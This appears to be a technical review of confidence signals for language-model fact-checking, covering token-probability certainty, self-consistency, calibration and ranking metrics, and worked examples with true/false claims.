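# Probabilistic certainty and self-consistency as signals for trusting a language model's fact-checking verdicts

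## What has to be decided, and how a confidence signal is judged

Automated fact-checking uses software to decide whether claims are true. A claim is a statement that someone can check and find true or false. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do much of this work. Given a claim by a person or a program, the model nearly always returns a verdict, whether or not it has the information needed to get it right. People who rely on the verdict therefore want a confidence signal, a number that is high when the verdict is right and low when it is wrong. Two such signals are widely used. Certainty is a score computed from the probabilities the model assigns to the words that state its verdict. Agreement, also called self-consistency, is the share of repeated answers that give the most common verdict.

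*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) combines a model's certainty with a test of its explanations to decide when to search for evidence. One of its examples is the claim "The capital of Australia is Sydney", which is false because the capital is Canberra. Suppose the model correctly answers "false". A system built around the model can accept that verdict, search for evidence and ask the model again with the results, or abstain, which usually means passing the claim to a person. Accepting takes no extra time or money, but it lets every confident mistake through. Searching takes both, and it can add irrelevant material to what the model reads. Abstaining takes up a person's attention.

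Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, express the choice as a rule with two thresholds. The model first gives a verdict from memory, and the system accepts it if the model's uncertainty is at or below the first threshold. Otherwise the system runs a web search, adds the results to the prompt and asks again. If the new uncertainty is at or below the second threshold, the system accepts the second verdict; if not, it abstains and flags the case for human review. They tested the rule on a related task, judging whether answers to general-knowledge questions were correct, and chose thresholds meant to keep the error rate among accepted verdicts below a set limit. With that limit at 20%, the system accepted the first verdict from Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, on about 45% of one set of trivia questions without searching.

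### From next-token probabilities to a verdict

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains how each token is chosen. The model has a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, and computes a raw score for each of them based on the text so far. A formula called softmax then raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which gives positive probabilities that add up to one. A decoder picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

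Suppose the model is given the Sydney claim and told to answer in one word, and that it gives "False" a score of 2, "True" a score of 0 and every other token a score low enough to ignore. Since e² is about 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, "False" gets a probability of 7.39/8.39, or about 0.88, and "True" gets about 0.12. The decoder can always take the most likely token, or it can sample, which means drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. With sampling, about one run in eight produces "True". Temperature is a setting that divides the scores before softmax. The probability of "False" rises to 0.98 at a temperature of 0.5, falls to 0.73 at 2, and approaches 1 near zero. Agreement between answers depends on this setting, since ten answers sampled at a temperature near zero will usually be identical.

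Sampling is only one source of variation in a model's verdicts. Hydari and Iqbal also list how a provider's servers batch requests and small numerical differences between runs. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, found that their fact-checker sometimes gave different verdicts for identical requests, and that the variation shrank when a single loaded copy of the model served them all.

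When the model answers without looking anything up, it relies on parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training and stored in its parameters, the numbers that define the model. This knowledge is sparser for recent events, rare names and specialist subjects. Retrieval compensates by fetching documents or search results and adding them to the prompt before the model gives its verdict.

Verbal confidence, which is obtained by asking the model how sure it is, works with any model, including those whose providers hide the token probabilities. However, the answer can depend heavily on how the question is asked. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models for their confidence on factual questions and mathematics problems in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one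 of five labels, and a bet in which a right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two and a pass scored nothing. If the formats measured the same thing, they would rank the questions similarly, but the rank correlations between them ranged from −0.07 to 0.25, where 1 means identical order. In the numerical format, 13,121 of 15,000 replies were 90 or higher, and on more than a quarter of those questions the same model passed when offered the bet.

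The last tool is a natural language inference (NLI) model, a separate classifier that is often much smaller than the language model. It takes two texts and gives probabilities that the first entails the second, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. For example, "Canberra is the capital of Australia" contradicts the Sydney claim, while "Sydney is the largest city in Australia" is neutral towards it. Fact-checking systems use NLI models to compare a claim with evidence, or a language model's explanations with one another.

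### Calibration and ranking

A confidence signal can be good in two separate ways. It is calibrated if its scores match the success rate, so that 80% of verdicts with a confidence of 0.8 are right. It ranks well if right verdicts get higher scores than wrong ones.

Suppose two checkers are each right on nine claims out of ten. The first reports 0.9 confidence in every verdict. It is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help find the wrong verdict because they are all the same. The second reports 0.6 for every right verdict and 0.5 for the wrong one. A threshold of 0.55 catches the error, but the scores are poorly calibrated, since verdicts at 0.6 are always right and those at 0.5 are always wrong. Poor calibration is much easier to fix than identical scores. Using claims whose truth is known, an engineer can map 0.6 to nearly 1 and 0.5 to nearly 0, but any remapping of the first checker's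 scores would still give every verdict the same score.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures the first virtue. It sorts verdicts into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = sum over bins of (verdicts in bin ÷ all verdicts) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The constant checker has an ECE of 0. The other has 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.41, which is dreadful.

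AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the second. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half (*Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, 2026). Every pair ties for the constant checker, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5, the same as guessing, while the other checker's is 1.

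The Brier score mixes the two. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. The constant checker gets 0.09 and the perfect ranker 0.169, so on this measure the uninformative signal wins. A decomposition from weather forecasting, which Ghosh and colleagues apply to language models, shows where the numbers come from:

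Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is squared calibration error. Resolution is how much accuracy varies between high and low scores, and uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy. For both checkers, uncertainty is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The constant checker's other two terms are zero. The ranker's resolution is 0.09, the maximum possible, but its reliability term is nearly twice as large, at 0.169.

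### Eight claims worked through

The table below gives eight verdicts from an imaginary checker, sorted by confidence. The last two columns give coverage and selective accuracy if the system accepts every verdict down to that row and abstains on the rest. Coverage is the share of claims that receive a verdict, and selective accuracy is the accuracy of those verdicts.

| Claim | Truth | Verdict | Confidence | Right? | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
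|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Australia is Sydney | false | false | 0.98 | yes | 1/8 | 100% |
| Everest is the highest mountain above sea level | true | true | 0.96 | yes | 2/8 | 100% |
| The Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon | false | true | 0.92 | no | 3/8 | 67% |
| Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes | true | true | 0.88 | yes | 4/8 | 75% |
| Wild penguins live in the Arctic | false | false | 0.84 | yes | 5/8 | 80% |
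| Bats are blind | false | false | 0.72 | yes | 6/8 | 83% |
| The capital of Turkey is Istanbul | false | true | 0.64 | no | 7/8 | 71% |
| Venus takes longer to turn on its axis than to orbit the Sun | true | false | 0.56 | no | 8/8 | 63% |

Pairing each of the five right verdicts with each of the three wrong ones gives fifteen pairs. The right verdict has the higher score in twelve of them, so AUROC is 0.80. In the other three, the wrong verdict about the Great Wall has the higher score. That mistake also accounts for half of the Brier score of 0.21.

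Selective risk is the error rate among accepted verdicts, or one minus selective accuracy, and the risk-coverage curve plots it against coverage. Here, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 increases risk, though one would expect it to fall. Accuracy drops from 83% on six claims to 67% on three, because the confident mistake now makes up a third of the accepted verdicts. The area under the curve (AURC) summarizes it in one number, and lower is better. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) computes AURC by averaging the risk at each step down the list, which gives 0.20 here.

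ECE is more awkward because it depends on the width of the bins. For the same checker, claims and scores, it is 0.33 with ten bins of width 0.1 and 0.19 with five bins of width 0.2. It falls because errors in opposite directions cancel inside a wide bin. Between 0.8 and 1.0, the Great Wall verdict was far too confident, while the four correct verdicts in the same bin were each a little underconfident.

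The ECE of real models also depends on how the bins are drawn. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, measured the verbal confidence of GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and academic knowledge, and got an ECE of 0.082 with ten bins, 0.095 with fifteen and 0.102 with twenty. With ten bins that held equal numbers of answers instead of covering equal ranges of confidence, the ECE was 0.051. This is partly because models often give the same few round numbers. Across six models, the three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of all replies, so most bins were nearly empty and a small shift in a boundary moved many answers into a different bin.

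There is no correct number of bins, because fewer bins hide miscalibration and more bins leave too few verdicts in each for a stable accuracy figure (*Understanding Model Calibration*, 2025). *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that for the squared version of ECE, no estimator is reliable on finite data without some assumption about the data. Two published ECE figures are comparable only if they use the same bins, and preferably the same claims.

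### Which measure bears on which decision

Suppose a newsroom has enough staff to check one claim in five. The verdicts most likely to be wrong should get the lowest confidence scores, and only the order of the scores matters. The measures to look at are AUROC and the risk-coverage curve, especially selective accuracy at 80% coverage. If the newsroom instead wants to estimate how many of ten thousand published verdicts are wrong, it needs calibrated scores, even if they don't rank the verdicts. For example, if 90% of the verdicts are correct, giving every verdict a score of 0.9 correctly predicts a thousand errors.

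Deciding whether to accept a single claim can require accurate probabilities or only a good ranking, depending on where the threshold comes from. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) scores a right answer at 1 − τ, a wrong one at −τ and an abstention at zero, so answering has a positive expected score exactly when the probability of being right exceeds τ. If a wrong verdict does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, τ is 0.9. Someone who trusts the numbers in the table and accepts everything above 0.9 takes three verdicts and scores 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.7, which is worse than abstaining on all eight. Someone who first looked at results on labelled claims would set the threshold at 0.95 and score 0.2. Both use the same ranking, but only the first person needs the scores to be accurate probabilities.

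This is why researchers disagree about the measures. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC rather than ECE, on the grounds that stated confidence is often on the wrong scale and that agreement among a few samples can take only a few values. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it ignores whether confidence scores match actual accuracy. Their argument is strong when a reader is shown "80% sure", but ranking, which AUROC measures, matters more for a system that sets its threshold on labelled data.

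The choice of measure can reverse a comparison. Ghosh and colleagues compared verbal confidence with agreement among ten samples on the same 842 questions, of which the models had answered 28% correctly. Verbal confidence had the better ECE with ten bins, 0.033 against 0.068 for agreement. But it had the worse resolution, 0.032 against 0.064, and the worse Brier score, 0.171 against 0.147. After rescaling, verbal confidence stayed close to the average success rate, which kept its ECE low but did less to separate right answers from wrong ones. The study used questions and mathematics problems with models of at most 7 billion parameters, so the sizes of the gaps may not carry over to fact-checking with larger models. The reversal itself follows from how the measures are calculated and can occur with any task or model.

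A selective accuracy figure means little unless we know what a rival system achieves at the same coverage. Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, tested a fact-checker built on GPT-5.4 that could reply "uncertain". It abstained on six of 95 claims and reached a selective accuracy of 97.8% on the rest. A simpler system, which used the same model with iterative web search but no abstention, reached 97.9% on all 95. Each system made two mistakes, but the simpler one also gave verdicts on the six claims the other had skipped. Yang acknowledges that the search system was stronger overall.

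None of these measures is enough to decide between searching and abstaining, because a low score does not show why confidence is low. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense separate doubt caused by missing knowledge, which retrieval can reduce, from doubt caused by an ambiguous input, which it cannot. For example, "Georgia's capital is Atlanta" is true of the American state and false of the country, and a search will find many pages about both.

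### Two labels, and a third of a different kind

Much of the research on confidence signals uses question answering, where the model writes its answer freely. Accuracy and agreement have to be interpreted differently for true/false verdicts. With two labels in equal numbers, guessing is right half the time, so an accuracy of 60%, which would be respectable on hard open questions, is only slightly better than chance. When the labels are uneven, always choosing the more common one does better than guessing. In Yang's set, 57 of the 95 claims were true, so a checker that always said "true" would have scored 60%. Chance agreement is also higher with only two labels. If a model chose between them at random ten times, its more frequent answer would make up 62% of the total on average, whereas ten random guesses at an obscure date of birth would seldom match.

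In other respects, a verdict is easier to handle than an open answer. It is only a word or so long, and the system can read that word's probability directly. For open answers, Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different continuations of twenty tokens. Many of these may express the same correct answer, so no single sequence's probability represents the model's confidence. Marking an open answer also takes judgement. Badshah and colleagues used three methods to decide whether an answer matched the reference: exact wording, word overlap and a second language model.

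Some fact-checking systems also use the label "not enough information", which describes the available evidence rather than the model's confidence. The label became standard with *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a set of 185,445 claims that annotators checked against Wikipedia. They used the label when nothing in Wikipedia could support or refute a claim. One example is "Shakira is Canadian". A Wikipedia sentence calls her a Colombian singer, but people can hold two nationalities, and the guidelines told annotators not to use their own knowledge of the world. Without more explicit evidence, the right label was "not enough information", however sure the annotator felt.

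The label therefore applies to a claim together with a body of evidence, as *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) puts it. The claim itself may be plainly true or false. A model can be confident that the evidence is insufficient, or confident in another verdict when the evidence is insufficient. Qiu and colleagues trained a small classifier on examples where a blank marker stood in for the missing evidence, then tested it on 54 claims with evidence that was on topic but inconclusive. It labelled none of them "not enough information" and gave that label an average probability of 0.013, so a threshold on confidence would have stopped few of these errors.

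In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) separate abstention from a verdict of "not enough information" in their system for scientific claims. An NLI model compares the claim's parts with the evidence, which yields "supports", "refutes" or "not enough information". The system then uses a separate confidence threshold to determine whether to release that label, so it can withhold even a verdict of "not enough information".

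A system's abstentions are hard to interpret when it blurs the distinction. Pavlíček and colleagues examined 34 claims that had a definite answer but that their system had labelled "not enough information". For 33 of them, the model already had the complete evidence, so more searching would not have helped. The model itself had abstained in 15 of these cases. In the other 18 it had reached a verdict, but the engineers' validation rules had overturned it. For the claim that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions to the country, for example, the model found the refuting passage and correctly reasoned that the claim was false, but then wrote "supported" in the verdict field. This mismatch triggered the rules, which replaced the verdict with "not enough information".

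When evidence is missing, a model may still give the right verdict from parametric knowledge. For that reason, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), which withholds evidence on purpose, does not treat a definite verdict in that condition as a clear error. Whether it is an error depends on what the user asked. "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" and "Do these documents show that Sydney is the capital of Australia?" are different questions, and a confidence score is only meaningful for one of them at a time.

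## Certainty read from the model's token probabilities

To get a certainty score, an engineer gives the model a claim, tells it to answer "True" or "False", and reads the probabilities it assigns to the next token. The calculation starts from the raw scores, called logits. A label usually has several tokens, since most vocabularies contain separate entries for "True", "true" and "TRUE", and for the same words with a space in front. A program that looks up only one of them can miss much of the label's probability. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, adds up the common single-token variants of each label before comparing the two:

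share of True = P(True) ÷ (P(True) + P(False)) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(t − f))

Here t is the log of the sum of e^logit over all variants of "True", and f is the same quantity for "False".

Suppose t is 2.0 and f is 0.5. Since e^2.0 is 7.39 and e^0.5 is 1.65, True gets a probability of 7.39/9.04, or 0.82, and False gets 0.18. The verdict is "true", and its certainty can be measured as the larger probability, 0.82, or the margin between the two, 0.64. It can also be measured by entropy, the sum of −p ln p over the labels, which is 0.48 here. Entropy runs from 0, when one label has all the probability, to 0.69, when the two labels are equally likely, so low entropy means high certainty.

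With two labels, all of these scores put claims in the same order because they depend only on the size of the gap between t and f. They can disagree once "not enough information" is added as a third label. For example, one claim might have shares of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another 0.46, 0.27 and 0.27. The first verdict is more certain by largest share and by entropy, but less certain by margin (0.01 against 0.19), because its top two labels are nearly tied.

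Dividing by P(True) + P(False) also discards the total probability of the two labels. If the model gives 0.08 to "True", 0.02 to "False" and most of the rest to "The", the share of True is 0.80, the same as if the labels had received 0.80 and 0.20. But in the first case the model was about to write a sentence, which might have ended in a different verdict. The total is therefore worth recording along with the score.

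### Temperature scaling

Suppose verdicts with a score of 0.82 are right only 68% of the time on a set of labelled claims. Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing the saved logits by a temperature T. Sampling uses the same division, but here it doesn't affect what the model writes. With T = 2, the logits 2.0 and 0.5 become 1.0 and 0.25, and the shares change from 0.82 and 0.18 to 0.68 and 0.32.

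Researchers usually choose T by minimising the negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability given to the correct label. Phalod fitted T on a fifth of each dataset, using at least 50 examples.

For two-label verdicts, changing T affects calibration but not the ranking of claims. Setting T to 2 halves every gap between the logits, so the gap of 1.5 becomes 0.75 and the claims stay in the same order. ECE can therefore improve a great deal while AUROC and the risk-coverage curve stay the same. With three labels, changing T can also change the ranking. Setting T to 0.5 squares the shares and rescales them to add up to one. The claim at 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 then has a largest share of 0.51, and the one at 0.46, 0.27 and 0.27 has 0.59, so their order reverses.

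### Asking the model to check its own verdict

Kadavath and colleagues introduced a related score with a confusingly similar name, P(True), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). After the model answers a question, a second prompt shows it the question and its answer and asks whether the answer is correct. P(True) is the probability of "True" in response to that second prompt. If the model has said that "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is false, "True" means that this verdict was right, so the claim is false. The two scores can differ, and P(True) needs a second run of the model.

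Phalod tested whether the second run is worth doing. Five open models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The program scored each option by the log-probability of its text and picked the highest-scoring one. Adding up the log-probabilities of an option's tokens favours short options, since each token contributes a negative number, so a common alternative is to average them. The self-check judged the answer with the highest average. The table gives the AUROC of each score under the default prompt.

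| Model | ARC: average | ARC: self-check | ARC: sum | TruthfulQA: average | TruthfulQA: self-check | TruthfulQA: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.693 | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.533 | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |

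On the science questions, the self-check gave by far the best ranking for three of the five models. With the error rate held to 10%, Qwen-7B could answer 46% of the questions using the self-check, 33% using the sum and 1% using the average. TinyLlama and the DeepSeek model gained little or nothing from the self-check, but they answered only 28% of these questions correctly, which is close to guessing.

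On TruthfulQA, the self-check never beat the sum, which needs no second run. TinyLlama's self-check was worse than chance. Phalod suggests that a model may detect errors in its reasoning but miss fluent falsehoods, though the two sets of questions differ in too many ways to prove this. If that is right, it is a problem for fact-checking, where many of the claims are popular misconceptions.

When the verdict is a single token, the sum and the average are equal, and neither is affected by differences in option length. We therefore can't tell from Phalod's results how much a self-check adds to the verdict probability of a true/false fact-checker.

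### Claims taken from longer text

When the claims to check come from something the model itself wrote, such as a biography, the model has already assigned a probability to every word of each claim. Multiplying these probabilities together can be a misleading measure of a claim's accuracy, because a word can have a low probability for reasons unrelated to the facts. In *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024) point out that probability may be spread over different wordings of the same fact, or over different facts that could come next. A low probability suggests a mistake only when the probability is spread over conflicting versions of the same fact.

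Their score, claim-conditioned probability (CCP), uses an NLI model to tell these cases apart. It takes the ten most likely alternatives at each word, puts each one in place of the original word, and asks the NLI model to compare the new text with the old. Alternatives that entail the original count as the same meaning. Those that contradict it count as rival versions of the fact, and neutral ones drop out:

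CCP of a word = probability of alternatives with the same meaning ÷ probability of alternatives with the same or a contradictory meaning

Suppose a model writes "He trained as a doctor", and for the last word it assigned a probability of 0.40 to "doctor", 0.20 to "physician", 0.15 to "lawyer" and 0.25 to "young" (as in "as a young man"). The plain probability of "doctor" is 0.40. Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) adds the 0.20 for "physician", which has the same meaning, and divides by the total for "doctor", "physician" and "lawyer", which contradicts the claim. It leaves out "young" because that word begins a different statement. CCP is therefore (0.40 + 0.20) ÷ (0.40 + 0.20 + 0.15) = 0.80. Function words such as "the" get a CCP of 1, and the score for the whole claim is the product of the CCPs of its words.

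Fadeeva and colleagues had several models write biographies of famous people, split the texts into single claims, and labelled the English ones with FactScore, an automatic checker that uses Wikipedia. For Mistral 7B, CCP had an AUROC of 0.66, against 0.59 for the plain product of probabilities and 0.53 for P(True). For the other English models, CCP beat the plain product by 0.04 to 0.07. On 100 claims that people labelled by hand, CCP reached 0.78 without access to evidence, slightly above the 0.72 that FactScore reached with it. A hundred claims is too few to support a strong conclusion from that difference, especially as all the subjects were famous.

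CCP has held up fairly well since. Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel Token Contradiction*, retested it on 9,359 claims from 16 models, and it still had the best overall AUROC. But its most accurate settings added 46% to text generation time on a GPU and 369% on a CPU, whereas Fadeeva and colleagues had measured an overhead of 8%.

CCP also raised too many false alarms. Over thresholds that catch at most a fifth of the wrong claims, its precision averaged 0.69, so roughly three in ten flagged claims were right. Dentan and colleagues' new method scored 0.78. It replaces the NLI model with word counts from Wikipedia, on the idea that rival facts such as "$1,699" and "$1,499" tend to appear next to the same words, while "an" and "the" do not.

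### Output probabilities against hidden states

These methods use the model's output probabilities. The model's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer before producing an output, may contain information about truth that those probabilities lack. Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, compared the two sources on nine sets of claims, which were written by people, generated from templates or produced by language models. They tested three open models of up to about 8 billion parameters without giving them any evidence.

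Among the scores based on output probabilities, the probability of the claim's own text did best, with an average AUROC of 0.688. CCP scored 0.619, perhaps because the model being tested had not written most of the claims, which made its word probabilities a weaker indication of its knowledge. INTRA, the paper's new method, did best overall, at 0.733. It trains a small classifier on the hidden states of each middle layer and combines the classifiers' scores.

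The paper concludes that internal signals do better, but its own averages only partly support this. Of the seven trained methods that use hidden states and have results for all three models, only three beat the simple text probability. The other four scored between 0.657 and 0.680. Several did well on the type of claim they were designed for and poorly on others, a serious weakness in a fact-checker that has to handle all kinds of claims. The trained methods also need labelled training data and access to the model's internals.

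The comparison provides little evidence about certainty as a verdict score, because none of its output scores was the probability of a verdict. The probability of a claim's text depends on how common its words and subject are, as well as on whether it is true. Vazhentsev and colleagues found that this score worked better for popular subjects and failed on the rarest ones. A model may find "The capital of Australia is Sydney" a fairly likely sentence, because people often make that mistake, but can still put nearly all its probability on "False" when asked to judge it.

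### Certainty against verbal confidence

The alternative that takes the least computation is to ask the model how confident it is, but the evidence on whether this works is contradictory. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) asked models from four families (OLMo-3, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral) how confident they were in their answers. The AUROCs were between 0.28 and 0.36, meaning that the models tended to express more confidence when they were wrong. The average entropy of the answer's tokens did much better, with an AUROC of 0.757.

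Both figures come from a test in which half of the 200 questions had no correct answer, because they concerned invented people, nonexistent papers or future events. The AUROC for entropy measures how well it separated these from the answerable half. An ordinary fact-checker sees fewer unanswerable questions. The paper also gives little detail on how it collected the self-reports, and its figure captions are inconsistent about whether made-up answers have higher or lower entropy. Mason and Anand found that the entropy signal was inverted for citations, with the models producing fake references fluently and with lower entropy than real ones.

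A consistently inverted signal would still be useful, since reversing an AUROC of 0.30 gives 0.70, but other studies don't find consistent inversion. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, tested the small model that Apple makes available to app developers. On factual questions its average stated confidence was 98.8 out of 100, although most of its answers were wrong, and the AUROC was 0.47. Three other small models scored between 0.47 and 0.52. These scores are all near chance, so reversing them would not help. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports the same pattern across models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, which state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. It also reports that entropy from a single run separates right from wrong answers substantially better than stated confidence does.

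Yet in Vazhentsev and colleagues' comparison, a stated score was the best training-free method, with an AUROC of 0.720. Their prompt included ten examples and had the model reason before giving a score. Most of their claims came from other sources, whereas Pandey and colleagues had models rate their own answers. Differences like these seem likely to explain much of the disagreement, though no study here varies them one at a time.

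*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows that the text preceding an answer can change whether token probability or the model's stated confidence is the better signal of correctness. Kim and Kang tested five open models on four question sets. They kept each model's answer, stated confidence and correctness label fixed, and measured the probability of the same answer after different pieces of text. After the bare question, token probability had an AUROC of 0.568, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence. After the prompt that had produced the answer, token probability's AUROC rose to 0.757. Counting only clear differences, the better signal changed in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set.

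It makes sense to read certainty in the same prompt that produced the verdict, but the score is still not calibrated. In that prompt, the token score averaged 0.732 and exceeded the share of correct answers in all 20 combinations. After the bare question, it averaged 0.149 and was too low in 18 of them. Either score would need rescaling on labelled data before anyone could treat it as a probability of being right. These were also open answers, so the size of the effect may differ when the answer is "True" or "False".

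### Prompt wording and a leaning towards one label

Small changes to the instruction can matter even when the model has only two replies to choose from. Most of the shift that Kim and Kang measured came from the instruction, and moving the word "Answer:" had little effect. Phalod tried a second wording of the self-check, which described the task as an audit but still asked for "True" or "False". The new wording changed no model's AUROC by more than 0.026 on ARC-Challenge, but on TruthfulQA it raised Qwen-1.5B's AUROC from 0.548, which is close to chance, to 0.620, which is still weak.

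A prompt can also bias a model towards one label whatever the claim. Suppose the wording always adds 1 to the logit of "True". A claim whose logits favoured "False" by 1.5 now favours it by only 0.5, and the certainty of that verdict falls from 0.82 to 0.62. Another claim, whose logits favoured "True" by 0.5, now favours it by 1.5, and its certainty rises from 0.62 to 0.82. Temperature scaling can't restore the original ranking of the two claims, because it divides both gaps by the same number. The engineer has to estimate the bias from labelled claims and subtract it before computing certainty. One sign of this bias is that the checker labels 70% of a test set "true" when only half the claims are true.

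Models can also favour some labels over others when there are three to choose from. In *Veri-R1*, He, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested fact-checkers on sets with equal numbers of each label. The Qwen and Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters recognised fewer of the "not enough information" claims than the 3-billion-parameter versions did, and Qwen2.5-7B often labelled such claims refuted. He and colleagues attribute this to the larger models being more confident in their predictions, so uncertain verdicts are not necessarily easier to find when the model is more capable.

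### After written reasoning

Many fact-checkers have the model write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, which often makes the verdict more accurate but its probability much less informative. If the model has just written that Canberra is the capital of Australia and that the claim is therefore wrong, "False" is almost the only word that can follow. The probability then measures whether the verdict fits the reasoning, and would be just as high if the reasoning had started from a wrongly recalled fact.

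In *Veri-R1*, He and colleagues trained two small models, from the Qwen and Llama families, to search for evidence up to three times, reason about what they found and then choose "support", "refute" or "not enough information". The scores of the chosen labels were mostly close to certainty. For "support" and "refute", verdicts scoring above 0.95 were still right more often than those scoring below 0.85. Scores for "not enough information" were generally lower, and the relationship was reversed in both families, so a system that accepted these verdicts only above 0.95 would keep the less accurate ones.

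The effect is even stronger when an earlier answer stays in the prompt. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment in which vision-language models, which take images as well as text, answered a question, then reasoned and answered again several times with everything they had written still in the prompt. The log-probability of the first answer was clearly below zero. After one more round, the answer's log-probability was almost zero, meaning a probability of nearly 1. Confidence can rise this way even if the answer does not appear word for word in the reasoning. On multiple-choice questions, *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) reports that reasoning made models more confident, especially when they were wrong.

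Reading the probabilities earlier in the model's reasoning is of limited help. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) measured how strongly models favoured their final answer at each step of their reasoning. The values clustered near 0 and near 1, and in most cases the shift from low to high happened within a single sentence. This shift often came after only 13% to 23% of the reasoning with gemma-4-26B, and after 43% to 68% with gpt-oss-20b. An earlier reading would therefore come either before the model has settled on an answer or when its certainty is already high.

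Another approach uses the token probabilities of the reasoning itself, on the theory that a weak argument contains more unlikely tokens. DeepConf, which chooses among several pieces of reasoning, discards those with low token confidence. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) found that much of what this filter detects is the length of the reasoning. Length may well be related to difficulty, but it can be measured without token probabilities.

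An engineer wants the probability of the verdict averaged over all the reasoning the model might have written. A single run supplies only one term of that average, so estimating it takes repeated runs. Suppose the model checks a claim ten times, and seven runs end in "false" and three in "true", each with a certainty of 0.99. Each run looks nearly certain on its own, but the average probability of "false" is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.70.

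### Access to log-probabilities and temperature

These methods require access to token probabilities. An open model running on one's own hardware always provides them, along with the hidden states and the temperature setting. Mason and Anand wrote in March 2026 that commercial services were tending to give less access. Early services such as GPT-3 returned log-probabilities, while current frontier and reasoning models typically return only text. Apple's on-device model doesn't expose its internal probabilities to developers either, according to Pandey and colleagues. Access can vary between models from the same company, so it has to be checked for the exact model in use.

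Services that do return probabilities usually give them as logarithms, and often only for the few most likely tokens. Logarithms can be used directly, because the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the logits. In the earlier example, ln 0.82 − ln 0.18 is about 1.5. Short lists of tokens can make the signal less accurate. When Fadeeva and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's service returned at most five alternatives per token, and they suspect this is one reason CCP did worse on GPT-3.5. On an open model, reducing the list from ten to five lowered CCP's AUROC by 0.02. Mason and Anand still got AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.88 from lists of five on larger hosted models, again for separating answerable from unanswerable questions.

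The five most likely tokens often include both labels of a true/false verdict. If every variant of "False" is missing from the list, its exact probability is unknown but limited, since no missing token is more likely than the fifth one listed. For example, if four variants are missing and the fifth token has a probability of 0.001, the combined probability of "False" is at most 0.004.

Temperature scaling needs only the returned log-probabilities, so it works even if the service fixes the sampling temperature. A service may allow users to sample varied answers while hiding the probabilities. Pandey and colleagues could draw repeated answers from Apple's model without seeing any token probabilities. They ran the three comparison models through a hosted service at temperatures of 0 and 0.7.

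## Agreement among repeated answers

Repeated sampling gives a confidence score even when a service hides its token probabilities. A program sends the same prompt K times at a temperature above zero and reads the verdict in each reply. The most common verdict becomes the system's verdict, and its share of the replies becomes the score:

agreement = samples that give the most common verdict ÷ K

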